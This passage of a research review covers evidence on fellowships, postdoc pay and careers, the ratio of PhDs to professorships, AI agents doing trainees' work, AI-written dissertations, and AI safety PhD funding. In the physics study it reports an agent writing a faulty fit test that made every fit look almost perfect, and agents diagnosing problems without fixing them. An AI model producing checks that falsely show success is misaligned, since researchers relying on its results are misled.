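The evidence on whether the award's effects differ by gender is mixed. Graddy-Reed and colleagues found in 2019 that it increased men's research output but had no detectable effect on women's. This does not by itself show that the effects differed, because an effect of the same size can be detectable in one group and not in another. Bartolone and colleagues found almost no differences between men and women, except for a larger effect on women's patent applications during graduate school. Fellows averaged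 less than a quarter of an application each, so a few people could have produced that result.

### Research assistants and research jobs

Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016) found that research assistants in the biomedical sciences were more likely than fellows to take a research and development job, although one might expect fellows to do better if fellowship committees pick the best students. *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* reports their estimate of the difference as 4.6 to 11 percentage points for students who relied mainly on research assistantships. It suggests that PIs train and manage assistants more actively because the assistants' work contributes directly to the PIs' own output.

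That explanation fits NSF fellows' reports of slightly lower levels of training, but there are other possible explanations. PIs may hire the students who seem most committed to research. Foreign students cannot hold the main NSF and NIH fellowships unless they are permanent residents, and they may choose research jobs for reasons unrelated to their funding, such as visa rules. An assistant may also have learned a technique that a particular company wants, whereas a fellow working on their own project may have no obvious employer.

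Graddy-Reed and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about fellowships, but they studied four broad areas of science and awards made early in graduate school. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because NSF fellows were more likely to take academic research posts but no more likely to take research jobs in general. Fellowships may therefore do more to keep people in universities than in research.

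### Training grants

There is much less evidence on training grants, although NIH spent 2.3% of its budget on them in 2022. *Postdoctoral T32 training is correlated with obtaining an academic primarily research faculty position* (2024), the source of that figure, links T32 training to later posts as research faculty. But NIH picks strong programmes, and those programmes pick strong trainees, so one would expect this link even if the T32 seminars and development plans achieved nothing. The study also cites the finding that NIH fellowships lead to more research awards, but it concerns F32s, which applicants win with their own proposals.

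According to Jacob and Lefgren, Pion (2001) evaluated NIH's training of PhD students by comparing the trainees with other students at the same universities and with students at universities that had no NIH training support. The evaluation found little effect, but Jacob and Lefgren doubt that the groups were similar enough for the result to mean much.

A programme with more eligible students than places could assign the places by lottery. NIH could evaluate whole programmes by comparing departments that narrowly won a T32 with departments that narrowly missed one. It would have to count every student in each department, because a department that wins may simply move its best students onto the grant. Even then, a good result would not show whether the benefit came from the courses, the contact with other trainees or the extra money.

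### American awards in 2025 and 2026

The main fellowship studies cover people who applied between 1980 and 2011, and the number of awards and the real value of the stipend have changed since. NSF offered about 2,000 graduate fellowships a year in the early 2010s. In 2025 it offered 1,000 in April and added about 500 in June. For 2026–27 the number rose to 2,500. The stipend has risen 16% since 2012, much less than prices. If the money was the main benefit, the fellowship may now help recipients less than it did in the studies.

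The swing in numbers could provide a natural experiment. Some students who missed out in 2025 would probably have won with the same rating in 2026. Comparing students with equal ratings across the two years would avoid relying on NSF's choices between individuals, though the job market may also differ between the years. NSF would have to carry out or permit the study because it does not publish the ratings.

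NIH made far fewer first R01 awards in 2025 than in 2024, so an F32 fellowship may now add less to a postdoc's chance of winning one. The fellowship could matter more for whether she stays in research. *Building tomorrow's biomedical workforce*, a 2025 editorial, describes nationwide delays in federal grant reviews and significant cuts at NIH and NSF. A mentor who is waiting for a delayed grant has less money to support a postdoc whose fellowship application has failed.

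### Evidence for each type of support

The estimates for fellowships in the table are relative to whatever support unsuccessful applicants found instead.

| Type of support | Best evidence of an effect | No good causal evidence on |
|---|---|---|
| NIH postdoctoral fellowship | 0.7 to 1 more paper in five years; roughly 3 points more chance of an R01 | Whether freedom, money or prestige is responsible; originality of later work |
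| NSF graduate fellowship | More students finish; more take academic research posts; more papers and citations later | Money and prestige separately; most differences between fields |
| Research assistantship | In biomedicine, 4.6 to 11 points more likely than a fellowship to lead to a research and development job, though sorting may contribute | Skills learned; ability to choose good problems |
| Training grant | Only a correlation with research faculty posts | Any effect on trainees, including the effect of courses and other programme requirements |
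| Prestige without money | None | Any effect on careers or on science as a whole |

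## Earnings and career surveys of postdocs

The NIH fellowship estimates mostly compare one kind of postdoc with another, so they don't show whether someone with a new PhD gains by becoming a postdoc instead of going straight into a job.

Postdocs' later earnings and careers are more informative than their pay during the postdoc about whether they are apprentices or cheap skilled labour. On the first view, they accept low pay for a few years because they are learning skills that should later bring them higher pay or a laboratory of their own. On the second, the principal investigator pays them less than their work is worth, and the years do little for them outside the university. Low pay during the postdoc fits both views, because apprentices in Becker's theory also accept low wages.

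### Pay after a biomedical postdoc

Kahn and Ginther (2017), in *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine*, used NSF surveys of 10,402 people who earned biomedical PhDs in the United States between 1980 and 2010. They kept only subfields where more than 60% of graduates take a postdoc, to exclude fields where people take one mainly because they have no better offer. They compared graduates who started a postdoc within three years of the PhD with those who did not, adjusting for field, year, demographics and rough measures of ability, such as the rank of the PhD department.

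In the first four years after the PhD, the median salary was $44,724 for those who started as postdocs and $73,662 for those who did not, in 2013 dollars. Postdocs lasted 4.5 years on average. To recover the difference at a 3% interest rate, a former postdoc would have to earn about $8,000 a year more than the others for the next 25 years. Instead, ten years after the PhD, former postdocs were earning $12,002 a year less. The gap then narrowed, but it remained statistically significant until the thirteenth year.

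| Sector ten years after the PhD | Former postdocs' loss over 15 years | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research off the tenure track | $128,297 | 17% |
| Government and non-profits | $161,142 | 17% |
| Industry | $239,970 | 21% |

Low pay during the postdoc costs roughly $130,000 (4.5 years at $29,000 a year), which is about the whole loss for those who stayed in academic research. Those who went into industry lost another $110,000. Either industry pays beginners more than the average employer does, so these people gave up more pay during the postdoc, or former postdocs earn less once they reach industry.

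The table omits tenure-track professors because only 7.6% of people in tenured or tenure-track research jobs had skipped the postdoc, and most of those had graduated before 1995. A biologist who wants to be a professor therefore has little choice but to do a postdoc. But only 27.4% of former postdocs held a tenured or tenure-track research job ten years after the PhD, and only 21% of the latest graduates in the study did.

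Kahn and Ginther liken the postdoc to a tournament, in which many people work long hours for low pay to compete for a few prizes, and conclude that it does not behave like an investment in human capital. Suppose a graduate could either go straight into industry or take a postdoc that gives her a one-in-five chance of a professorship. If she doesn't get one, she joins industry anyway and ends up $240,000 worse off than if she had started there. She breaks even only if the professorship is worth $960,000 more to her than the industry career. That is a large premium, though some people may well value a professorship that highly.

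Differences in general ability are unlikely to explain the earnings loss, because graduates of better-ranked departments, and those who finished faster, were more likely to take a postdoc. The true loss may therefore be larger than the estimate. The loss could also arise because postdocs are better at academic research while those who skip a postdoc are better at other work. Kahn and Ginther reply that former postdocs should then earn more in academic research off the tenure track, but they earned less. That reply depends on how one assigns people to job categories.

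### When the skills fit the job

Diethorn and Marschke (2023), in *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties*, used the same surveys and found that former postdocs in those academic research jobs earned 16% more than colleagues who had skipped the postdoc. Kahn and Ginther had classified people by their job ten years after the PhD, while Diethorn and Marschke used the job each person held in each year. The choice matters because people move in and out of these jobs, and only 58% of those who ever held one did so at the ten-year mark. In industry, Diethorn and Marschke also found a loss, of 16% a year.

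They explain both results by the tasks people do at work. Three-quarters of postdocs mainly do basic research, but only 10% of former postdocs in industry do. Companies want people who can manage projects, do applied research and develop products, and a graduate who joined a company straight after the PhD has practised these for years. In an earlier version, *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties* (Diethorn and Marschke, 2021), accounting for each person's past tasks reduced the industry penalty by 65%, and the remainder could be due to chance. People partly choose their tasks, so some of that reduction may reflect differences between the people themselves rather than what they practised.

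The 2021 version also shows that the earnings gap between former postdocs and other PhDs depends on whether postdoc years count as work or as schooling. If they count as work, former postdocs earn 6% less in academia and 21% less in industry. If they count as schooling, former postdocs earn 10% more in academia, with no clear difference in most other sectors. The first method compares people who got their PhDs at the same time. The second compares former postdocs with people who have spent equally long in ordinary jobs, so it ignores the postdoc years. The first is more useful to a graduate deciding what to do next, because it takes into account the years a postdoc would take.

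Pay is also only part of the return to a postdoc. Diethorn and Marschke estimate that a postdoc raises the chance of a tenure-track research job by 21 percentage points and, among people in industry, the chance of a research position by 12 points. Someone who wants to do research at a company might reasonably accept lower pay for a better chance of doing so.

Denmark seems to have a similar pattern. *Switch between academia and industry leaves qualified workers in the lurch* (Research Professional News) describes a study of Danish PhDs 12 years into their careers. Those who had taken temporary university posts often earned less than their peers. Among those who later left academia, the gap was widest in the health sciences.

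### Why people take the post

Graduates who take a postdoc despite its high cost may be misjudging their chances. Sauermann and Roach (2016) surveyed 5,928 PhD students in science and engineering at 39 American research universities in 2010 and again in 2013. About 79% of those in the life sciences planned a postdoc, compared with 53% in other fields.

Survey respondents guessed, on average, that 14.75% of life science PhDs hold a tenure-track job five years after graduating, which was close to the latest official figure at the time of the second survey, 14.3%. The official figure later fell to 10.6%. Life science postdocs who wanted a faculty job were too optimistic about their own chances, but those in chemistry and physics were not.

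Life science postdocs reported knowing much less about careers outside academic research. Only 4% reported a severe lack of information about academic research careers, against 34% for careers in established companies and 42% for start-ups. In the first survey, 78% of life science students believed that a research job in industry required at least a year as a postdoc. That is doubtful as a general rule, because in Kahn and Ginther's data 45% of graduates who had skipped the postdoc were doing research ten years later, and industry was their most common employer.

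More than a third of the students who planned a postdoc did not rate a research professorship as their most attractive career. Students who had thought more about their careers were less likely to plan a postdoc, and Sauermann and Roach suggest that many treat it as the default. Among postdocs who had not planned to take the post, the most common reason for taking it was difficulty finding another job. This is what one would expect if people take postdocs while they wait for other jobs, and it means that a poor job market can increase the supply of postdocs when it ought to reduce it.

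### One professor, eight students

However well students plan, most cannot become professors. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, borrowed a measure from epidemiology, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. In their version, it is the number of PhDs whom one professor trains over a career:

*n* = (PhDs per professor per year) × (years in a career)

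If professors each train an average of *n* PhD graduates over their careers and the number of professorships stays constant, at most 1/*n* of those graduates can become professors in their field, because each professor leaves one vacancy on retiring. Larson and colleagues estimated *n* at 7.8 for American engineering in 2011, with a range from 1 to 19 across fields.

Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021, assuming a 20-year career. The average *n* was 8.1. At that rate, a department of 20 professors would produce about eight PhDs a year, or 162 in 20 years, while 20 posts would open, enough for about one graduate in eight. Across engineering, this share fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014 and has since stayed between 11% and 12%. The figures below are for 2018–21,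 excluding 2019.

| Field | PhDs per professor over a career | Share who could become professors |
|---|---|---|
| Materials engineering | 14.5 | 6.9% |
| Biomedical engineering | 11.9 | 8.4% |
| Computer science, outside engineering schools | 8.3 | 12.1% |
| Computer science, inside engineering schools | 7.9 | 12.6% |
| Mechanical engineering | 6.9 | 14.5% |

These shares are sensitive to the assumptions. If careers last 30 years instead of 20, the average of one in eight becomes one in twelve. If careers last 20 years but the number of posts grows by 2% a year, the average becomes about one in six. Kahn and Ginther report that tenured and tenure-track jobs in biomedicine increased by 150% between 1981 and 2013, while the number of American PhDs increased by 278%.

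Discover Magazine pointed out a more basic limitation, that many graduates do not want to be professors. If only half of them apply, an engineer who does has about a one in four chance of becoming one. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of whether a field trains too many people. But it does set a limit that better supervision cannot change, because making one student a stronger candidate only moves her ahead of somebody else.

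### Current pay and numbers

Postdocs' starting pay, adjusted for inflation, has hardly changed in fifty years, but their academic job prospects have worsened. According to The Transmitter's *Static pay, shrinking prospects fuel neuroscience postdoc decline*, NIH paid a new postdoc $10,000 in the mid-1970s, worth about $64,000 in early 2025, when the stipend was $61,008. In 1976, nearly 72% of recent biomedical postdocs held tenured or tenure-track jobs. The comparable figure for the life sciences is now about 26%.

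In 2023 an NIH working group recommended a minimum postdoc salary of $70,000, a five-year limit on postdocs and more support for staff scientists. NIH raised the minimum by 8% and said it would try to reach $70,000 within five years. Increases since then have been smaller. Seger (2025), in *Washington Update*, reports a rise of $1,644 to $62,652 for fiscal 2025, and NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends* (2026) sets the minimum at $63,480 for 2026 and the stipend at $77,076 for people with seven or more years' experience. If the minimum keeps rising by $828 a year, it will reach $70,000 in about eight years.

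The five-year limit might not help those who lose most. In Kahn and Ginther's data, people who went on to academic research had spent an average of 5.1 years as postdocs, compared with 4.2 years for those who went to industry. A limit would therefore cut short the training of future academics more often than that of people who go to industry.

NIH's pay scale is mandatory only for its own fellowships and training grants. Universities set the pay of postdocs on research grants, though agencies can influence it informally, according to *STEM* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The report found that postdocs earn about $60,000 a year, less than other people with the same education.

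Some postdocs have joined unions. The Transmitter reports minimum salaries of $68,460 at the University of Washington and $66,737 at the University of California, about a tenth above NIH's scale at the time. Both universities are in expensive places, so the unions may not be responsible for the whole difference. A contract for postdocs at NIH's own laboratories also reserves at least 10% of their working time for professional development, which a union of ordinary employees would be less likely to request. In November 2026, Harvard's union of about 2,600 academic workers, including postdocs, ended a week-long strike without a contract. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Academic Workers End Strike Without a Contract* (2026) reports that the university had doubled the raise it offered to 7%.

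The two views of the postdoc reappear in the argument over unions. In Inside Higher Ed, Evan Morris called unionisation a bad idea because "postdocs aren't burger flippers". Plombat (2026), a postdoc at the University of Michigan, replied in *Postdoc Unions are Essential for High-Quality University Research* that unions help research.

The number of postdocs fell from 65,681 in 2020 to 62,750 in 2022, then recovered to a record high in 2024, so reports of a shortage are partly out of date. People on temporary visas made up three-quarters of that recovery, according to NCSES, and now hold 58% of the posts. Biology still had 7.6% fewer postdocs in 2024 than in 2020. Applications for the F32 fellowship fell from 2,284 in 2012 to 1,188 in 2023, but this exaggerates the loss of interest in postdocs, because people can take a post on a principal investigator's grant instead.

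### Staff scientists as a substitute

A PI who cannot find or afford a postdoc has a few options. Nanthia Suthana, who needs neuroscientists with engineering skills at her laboratory in Los Angeles, told The Transmitter that she uses her operating grants to pay postdocs $70,000 to $85,000. The visa figures suggest that other PIs recruit abroad. A PI can also hire a staff scientist, a researcher with a PhD who has a longer-term job and no expectation of becoming a PI.

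If laboratories were replacing postdocs with staff scientists, staff numbers should have grown most where and when postdocs were scarcest. The table uses counts from NCSES's *Postdoc and nonfaculty researcher employment, by field*. Its "nonfaculty researchers" are the closest official category to staff scientists.

| Field | Postdocs, 2020–22 | Staff, 2020–22 | Postdocs, 2022–24 | Staff, 2022–24 |
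|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | −2,931 | +2,618 | +7,127 | +2,863 |
| Biology | −2,317 | +95 | +649 | +588 |
| Clinical medicine | −657 | +851 | +2,289 | +1,267 |
| Computing | +36 | +49 | +183 | +146 |

Clinical medicine may have replaced some postdocs with staff between 2020 and 2022, but staff growth in other fields looks more like a separate trend. Although the first row shows a fall in postdocs nearly equal to the rise in staff, biology accounted for most of the fall and gained hardly any staff. Staff numbers across all fields also grew just as fast after postdoc numbers rose again. Some of the growth outside clinical medicine may be postdocs who reached a time limit and got a new title.

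Cost is one obstacle to hiring staff scientists instead of postdocs, although a smaller one than it used to be. Staff scientists typically earn $80,000 or more, and $80,000 is 26% above NIH's rate for a new postdoc but only 4% above its top postdoc rate. They also have better benefits and more job security, so the PI takes on a longer commitment. Under a fixed budget, raising postdoc pay reduces the number of postdocs. The Transmitter reports that a $70,000 minimum would have eliminated just under 4,000 of about 30,000 NIH-funded postdoc positions.

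Staff scientists can do a postdoc's work and keep know-how in the laboratory that would otherwise leave every few years, but they do not become the next generation of PIs. The loss of future PIs might be modest at first. If 100 postdocs compete for 20 professorships, replacing 40 of them with staff still leaves three candidates for each post. The Janelia Research Campus in Virginia already works somewhat like this, with two to six people in each laboratory and skilled staff in shared facilities, but it is generously funded, so an ordinary biology department might not get the same results.

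### Apprentice or cheap labour

In biology, the apprenticeship view fits people who stay in academic research, where a postdoc is nearly compulsory and may raise pay. The labour view fits those who leave for industry, who outnumber the new professors. For many other postdocs, nobody has compared their earnings with what they would have earned otherwise. Kahn and Ginther's surveys leave out people with foreign doctorates, who held at least 21,647 of the posts in 2024 according to NCSES. They might otherwise have taken a job at home, so an American postdoc could be a good investment for them even at this pay.

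In computing, where companies compete for new PhDs, a postdoc probably gives up more salary per year than a biology postdoc does. But computing had only one postdoc for every 23 doctoral students in 2024, compared with one for every three in biology, so computing laboratories cannot depend much on postdocs' labour. Diethorn and Marschke's data cover only biomedicine, but if they are right about tasks, a computing postdoc should lose less when moving to a company that does similar research.

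Both views can be true of the same post because research skills are useful across laboratories but much less useful to a company that needs a project manager. Two postdocs may work in the same laboratory for the same pay, and one may become a professor while the other joins a drug company years behind those who went there directly. The PI gets the same work from both, and so has little to gain from helping the second one leave early.

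## Measurements and experiments on AI doing trainees' work

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can now do some of the work that PIs get from postdocs and students. A laboratory that gets its analyses from an agent will train students only if somebody values the training itself enough to cover its cost. How close laboratories are to that point depends on which parts of a student's work AI can do, and on what students still learn when AI does them.

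### What agents can already do

A measurement in experimental particle physics usually takes years and can fill most of a PhD. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave this work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They supplied a short request, archived collision data and a written guide to doing such analyses, much like the guidance a research group gives a new student. The agents chose which collisions to keep, estimated the background, worked out the uncertainties, fitted a statistical model and wrote the report, while other agents reviewed each stage. A person had to approve only the last step, when the agents looked at the full data. Each analysis took about ten hours on a $200-a-month subscription.

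Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the agents' numbers with published values, and eight agreed to within two standard deviations. Some of that agreement means little. For one decay of the Higgs boson, the agents measured a signal strength of 1.20 ± 1.13, which is also compatible with no signal. The published figure, from a larger set of data, was 1.01 ± 0.41. But one of the analyses produced the first map of how jets of particles split in collisions between electrons and positrons.

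The agents made mistakes that a supervisor would recognise. In the Higgs analysis, an agent wrote a faulty test of how well its model fitted the data, and every fit looked almost perfect until the agent replaced the test. Agents also tended to diagnose a problem correctly and then not fix it. Moreno and colleagues think writing analysis code teaches students little after a short initial phase, and would rather students develop physical intuition and learn to judge whether a result is trustworthy. They accept that students must still be able to check the code. It is an open question whether a physicist who has never written a goodness-of-fit test would notice that one was wrong.

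A student who leaves the coding to an agent still has to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding in AI research. A human expert or an AI model proposed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all. There were eight tasks, such as choosing the data for training a language model, and each attempt had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best expert's attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much.

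The models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. The models have therefore improved recently mainly by reaching good results sooner. The tasks gave quick, clear feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems themselves, so they did not test whether the models could pick an interesting problem, which they count as part of research taste.

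In research done on computers, AI thus seems strongest at planning and performing experiments, which most of the Japanese life scientists surveyed earlier had been responsible for as students. But its strengths and weaknesses can also fall within a single stage of a project. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, argues that every stage of social science contains some steps that people can write down as rules and others that need unwritten knowledge of the field. For example, an agent might correctly run a regression on survey answers without knowing that respondents tend to misread one of the questions.

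AI has changed bench work less, according to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026). A cell biologist still has to feed her cells, but her bench skills may become less scarce. *陶哲轩发出预警，AI会让我们失去下一代科学家吗？* (刘, 2026) reports from a conference in Shanghai that the Princeton professor Mengdi Wang is developing LabOS, a system that guides and checks experiments. Wang says it lets first-year undergraduate interns carry out precise procedures almost as well as people with long training.

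### AI writing in dissertations

The largest study of what PhD students hand over to AI looks at their writing. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) collected the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned STEM PhDs at American universities between 2019 and May 2026. This covers nearly all such graduates, except in engineering, where coverage is 85%. They ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, along with the full text of a random sample of dissertations. In that sample, AI writing in the abstract was a good sign of AI writing in the rest of the dissertation.

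*使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李 2026) reports that the AI detector Pangram flagged 1.7% of dissertation abstracts in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026. The share was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36%. Pangram classified nine in ten of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-written. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclose any use of AI. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg 2026) reports lower rates in philosophy, where the same team, at Weinberg's request, found AI writing in 7.8% of abstracts from 2025 and 11.1% of those from 2026 so far.

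As Weinberg points out, such figures do not show how students used AI. One student may have written a careful draft in Korean and asked for an English version. Another may have had an agent do the analysis and then written every sentence herself, in which case Pangram would not flag her dissertation. Using AI for the research itself seems to be common. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026) reports a survey of 83 students in professional programmes, 79 of whom used AI for their thesis. Of those, 62% used it to develop research questions or claims and 61% to analyse data.

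Gross and colleagues then found the graduates' jobs on LinkedIn and compared people from the same programme and year. Among those who had been undergraduates in the United States, people with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to enter academia and 16% more likely to go into industry. The link between AI-written abstracts and academic jobs was weaker for graduates who had been undergraduates elsewhere.

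AI could be the cause. Gross and colleagues argue that researchers often discover flaws in their logic when they have to state an idea precisely, so a student who does not write may understand her own work less well. Alternatively, students who were leaving anyway may use AI more. Gross told reporters that students bound for industry may expect nobody to judge them on their dissertation.

A small difference in AI use between students who were always going to stay in academia and those who weren't would be enough to produce the whole gap. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 students were always going to stay, and that 105 of them (26%) use AI, compared with 195 (33%) of the other 600. Then 35% of AI users (105 of 300) and 42% of non-users (295 of 700) stay in academia. Users are 17% less likely to stay, even though AI has changed nobody's skills or plans.

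The timing also supports this explanation for now. Most people who graduated by May 2026 had started their PhD before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the early chatbots could do little of their research. AI has therefore had less time to weaken their training than it will have had for students who started in 2025. Gross and colleagues found few universities with AI rules that explicitly cover dissertations. If universities adopt such rules at different times, comparing their students before and after the rules take effect would be a better test than comparing AI users with non-users.

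### Performance with AI and skill without it

Randomised trials remove this selection effect. The clearest is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), in which nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. All then took an examination without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did much better in practice than those with only books and notes but worse in the examination, and did not realise that they had learned less.

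Results from programming are mixed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly sooner and knew less about the library afterwards. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners in Introductory Programming*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) found no such harm among 69 beginners aged 10 to 17.

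| Trial | Performance with AI | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | 48% higher marks | 17% lower marks |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor that gives hints | 127% higher marks | No detectable difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | No detectable gain in speed | 50% on a quiz, against 67% for the others |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 80% higher scores | No detectable difference |

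The results in the middle column do not reliably predict those in the last column. A teacher who saw only the practice sessions in Turkey would have concluded that both forms of AI were excellent for learning. A PI has much the same problem, because papers and working code show what a student can do with AI, not necessarily without it.

How people use the assistant also seems to affect how much they learn. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who asked it to explain concepts did well on the quiz, and those who had it write everything did badly. However, the programmers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have both asked more questions and learned more.

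These trials lasted hours or weeks and involved schoolchildren or programmers, so they are weak evidence about a five-year PhD. Skill without AI may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a physicist will have AI at work just as she has a computer. She needs to do better than the AI alone, like the trainee in Garicano and Rayo's model. A more useful trial would give students analyses written by AI agents, with planted errors, and record which students find them. If students who had written their own code for a year found no more errors than students who had delegated it, Moreno and colleagues would be right that most of that coding taught them little.

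### What scientists report, and whether PIs want fewer students

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they spent most of that time on more research. They also reported a substantial need to check AI's output. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. A biology PI with a growing list of ideas to test might want more students at the bench, even if AI could write all the papers.

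Someone also has to do the checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a task required more expertise. Checking may therefore suit experienced researchers better than beginners. (Liao and colleagues work for OpenAI, and most of Codreanu's team for Google, so both groups have an interest in the answer, though growing backlogs are hardly an advertisement.)

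Nature surveyed 3,785 PhD students in 2025. Powell (2025) reports in *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* that 45% of those in the United States used AI tools at least weekly, but only 20% were comfortable using them to design experiments and 16% to write a research article. Worldwide, three-quarters thought AI could make students more efficient, and 65% feared it would weaken their thinking, research and writing skills.

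A more recent survey suggests why students might use AI for things they would rather do themselves. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and October 2026. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 54.8% of those who used AI for research did not enjoy it. One respondent's advisor expected heavy use of AI, which left less room to learn things slowly. Another respondent had been given AI-generated proofs to check by several professors, and felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker". Others had benefited, including one who could now get questions about a paper answered without waiting to meet an advisor, which helps when supervisors have little time.

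Almost 70% of the respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Participation was voluntary, so worried people may have been more likely to respond. In the summer of 2026, an Understanding AI reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* and was surprised by how many were optimistic. Young scientists can also lose interest in academia for reasons other than AI. *Before the Exodus?* describes a survey of 916 biomedical PhD students and postdocs shortly after changes to American science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than would have said so six months earlier.

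The same funding changes make it hard to tell whether PIs now want fewer students because of AI. Doctoral admissions at major American research universities fell by 15% for autumn 2026, mainly because of cuts in federal research money. Nobody has separated out any effect of AI. One respondent to the mathematicians' survey feared that administrators would choose $2,000 worth of AI over a $40,000 postdoc. If AI is reducing demand for students in a similar way, groups that work entirely on computers should have cut student numbers by more than laboratory groups that lost a similar share of their grants. Departments already have the records to make this comparison.

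### Who will do the starter problems?

Supervisors in mathematics usually start new students on problems easier than the famous open ones, so that they get a first paper and some experience. The mathematician Terence Tao worries that these starter problems are exactly the kind AI has learned to solve. 刘 reports that Tao accepts that AI can write papers at the level of a graduate student, but points out that replacing students with AI will not produce the next generation of mathematicians. Tao compares mathematics to a long hike and AI to a helicopter that drops people near the destination. Hikers notice things on the way that may turn out to matter more than the destination.

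One response is to give students the starter problems anyway. A respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues got a first paper by doing simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed, and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD. AI could now do those calculations easily. The respondent argues that a good small project should still go to a student. But the older student would no longer need the help, so the mentoring would be a favour rather than a return for useful work.

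The other response is to start students on harder work. Tao suggests more ambitious projects for students, who would also have to learn to verify what AI produces. The earlier example, in which a PI preferred a safe project to a risky one for a student in her last year, gives some support to this. If an agent can do the safe project, the student adds nothing by repeating it, and the PI should now give her the risky one, from which she learns more.

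Giving the student the risky project works only if the agent cannot do it too and the student is ready for it. A beginner who has never completed an easy proof may not be able to tell whether a hard one is going wrong. The PI may decide that an even chance of a paper does not justify a stipend, and take no student. The student still needs a paper to get a job, so she bears more of the risk than before unless employers change what they ask for.

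### What a paper shows about its author

Employers use papers to judge people because writing a good one used to require understanding it. Suppose half of all applicants for a post understand their field well, and that 80% of these have a good paper, compared with 20% of the rest. An applicant with a good paper then has an 80% chance of understanding the field well. If AI raises the two shares to 90% and 70%, that chance falls to 56%, barely above the 50% for all applicants, even if the papers are as correct and useful as before.

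A respondent to the mathematicians' survey found an AI-generated paper that was highly relevant to a project but could not work out what its main theorem stated. None of its human authors could clarify the theorem, and the project stalled for several weeks. Another respondent avoided AI in order to learn, but worried that students who used it would publish more and so look better to employers.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 conference to come with a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says it introduced the rule because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, so the rule tests whether an author understands the result, but not who found it. One of the surveyed mathematicians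 proposed the same requirement for journals.

A video is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, and one author's understanding doesn't show that the co-authors understand the work too. Live questions are harder to prepare for. Tao has moved towards oral examinations and projects in his teaching, and a hiring committee could likewise ask a candidate how dropping one assumption would affect the proof.

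Research on training has the same problem. Most studies of advisors and fellowships count papers, which was reasonable for people who trained before 2023. For someone who starts a PhD now, a higher count could reflect better teaching or access to better AI tools. Feldon and colleagues instead scored students' own unedited research writing, but anyone repeating their study today would have to watch the students write to be sure that AI didn't do it for them.

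## Programme records on AI safety PhD funding and academic groups

An AI safety PhD is doctoral research aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI. It includes research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Students do most of this work on computers, so AI agents can already do part of it. AI companies and non-profits also pay people without a PhD to work on the same questions for a few months, an option that cell biologists don't have.

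NCSES does not treat AI safety as a separate field, so its surveys cannot show how many PhD students work on it or who funds them. Many presumably rely on the same assistantships as other computer science students. A few programmes fund AI safety training specifically and publish their terms.

### Fellowships from charities

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, awards a PhD fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year in the United States, Britain or Canada, and a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. NSF's graduate fellowship pays $37,000 a year for three years, so a Buterin fellow is less likely to need an assistantship later.

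Fellows can choose their own project, provided it could help prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Making AI more capable does not qualify by itself, and neither does stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

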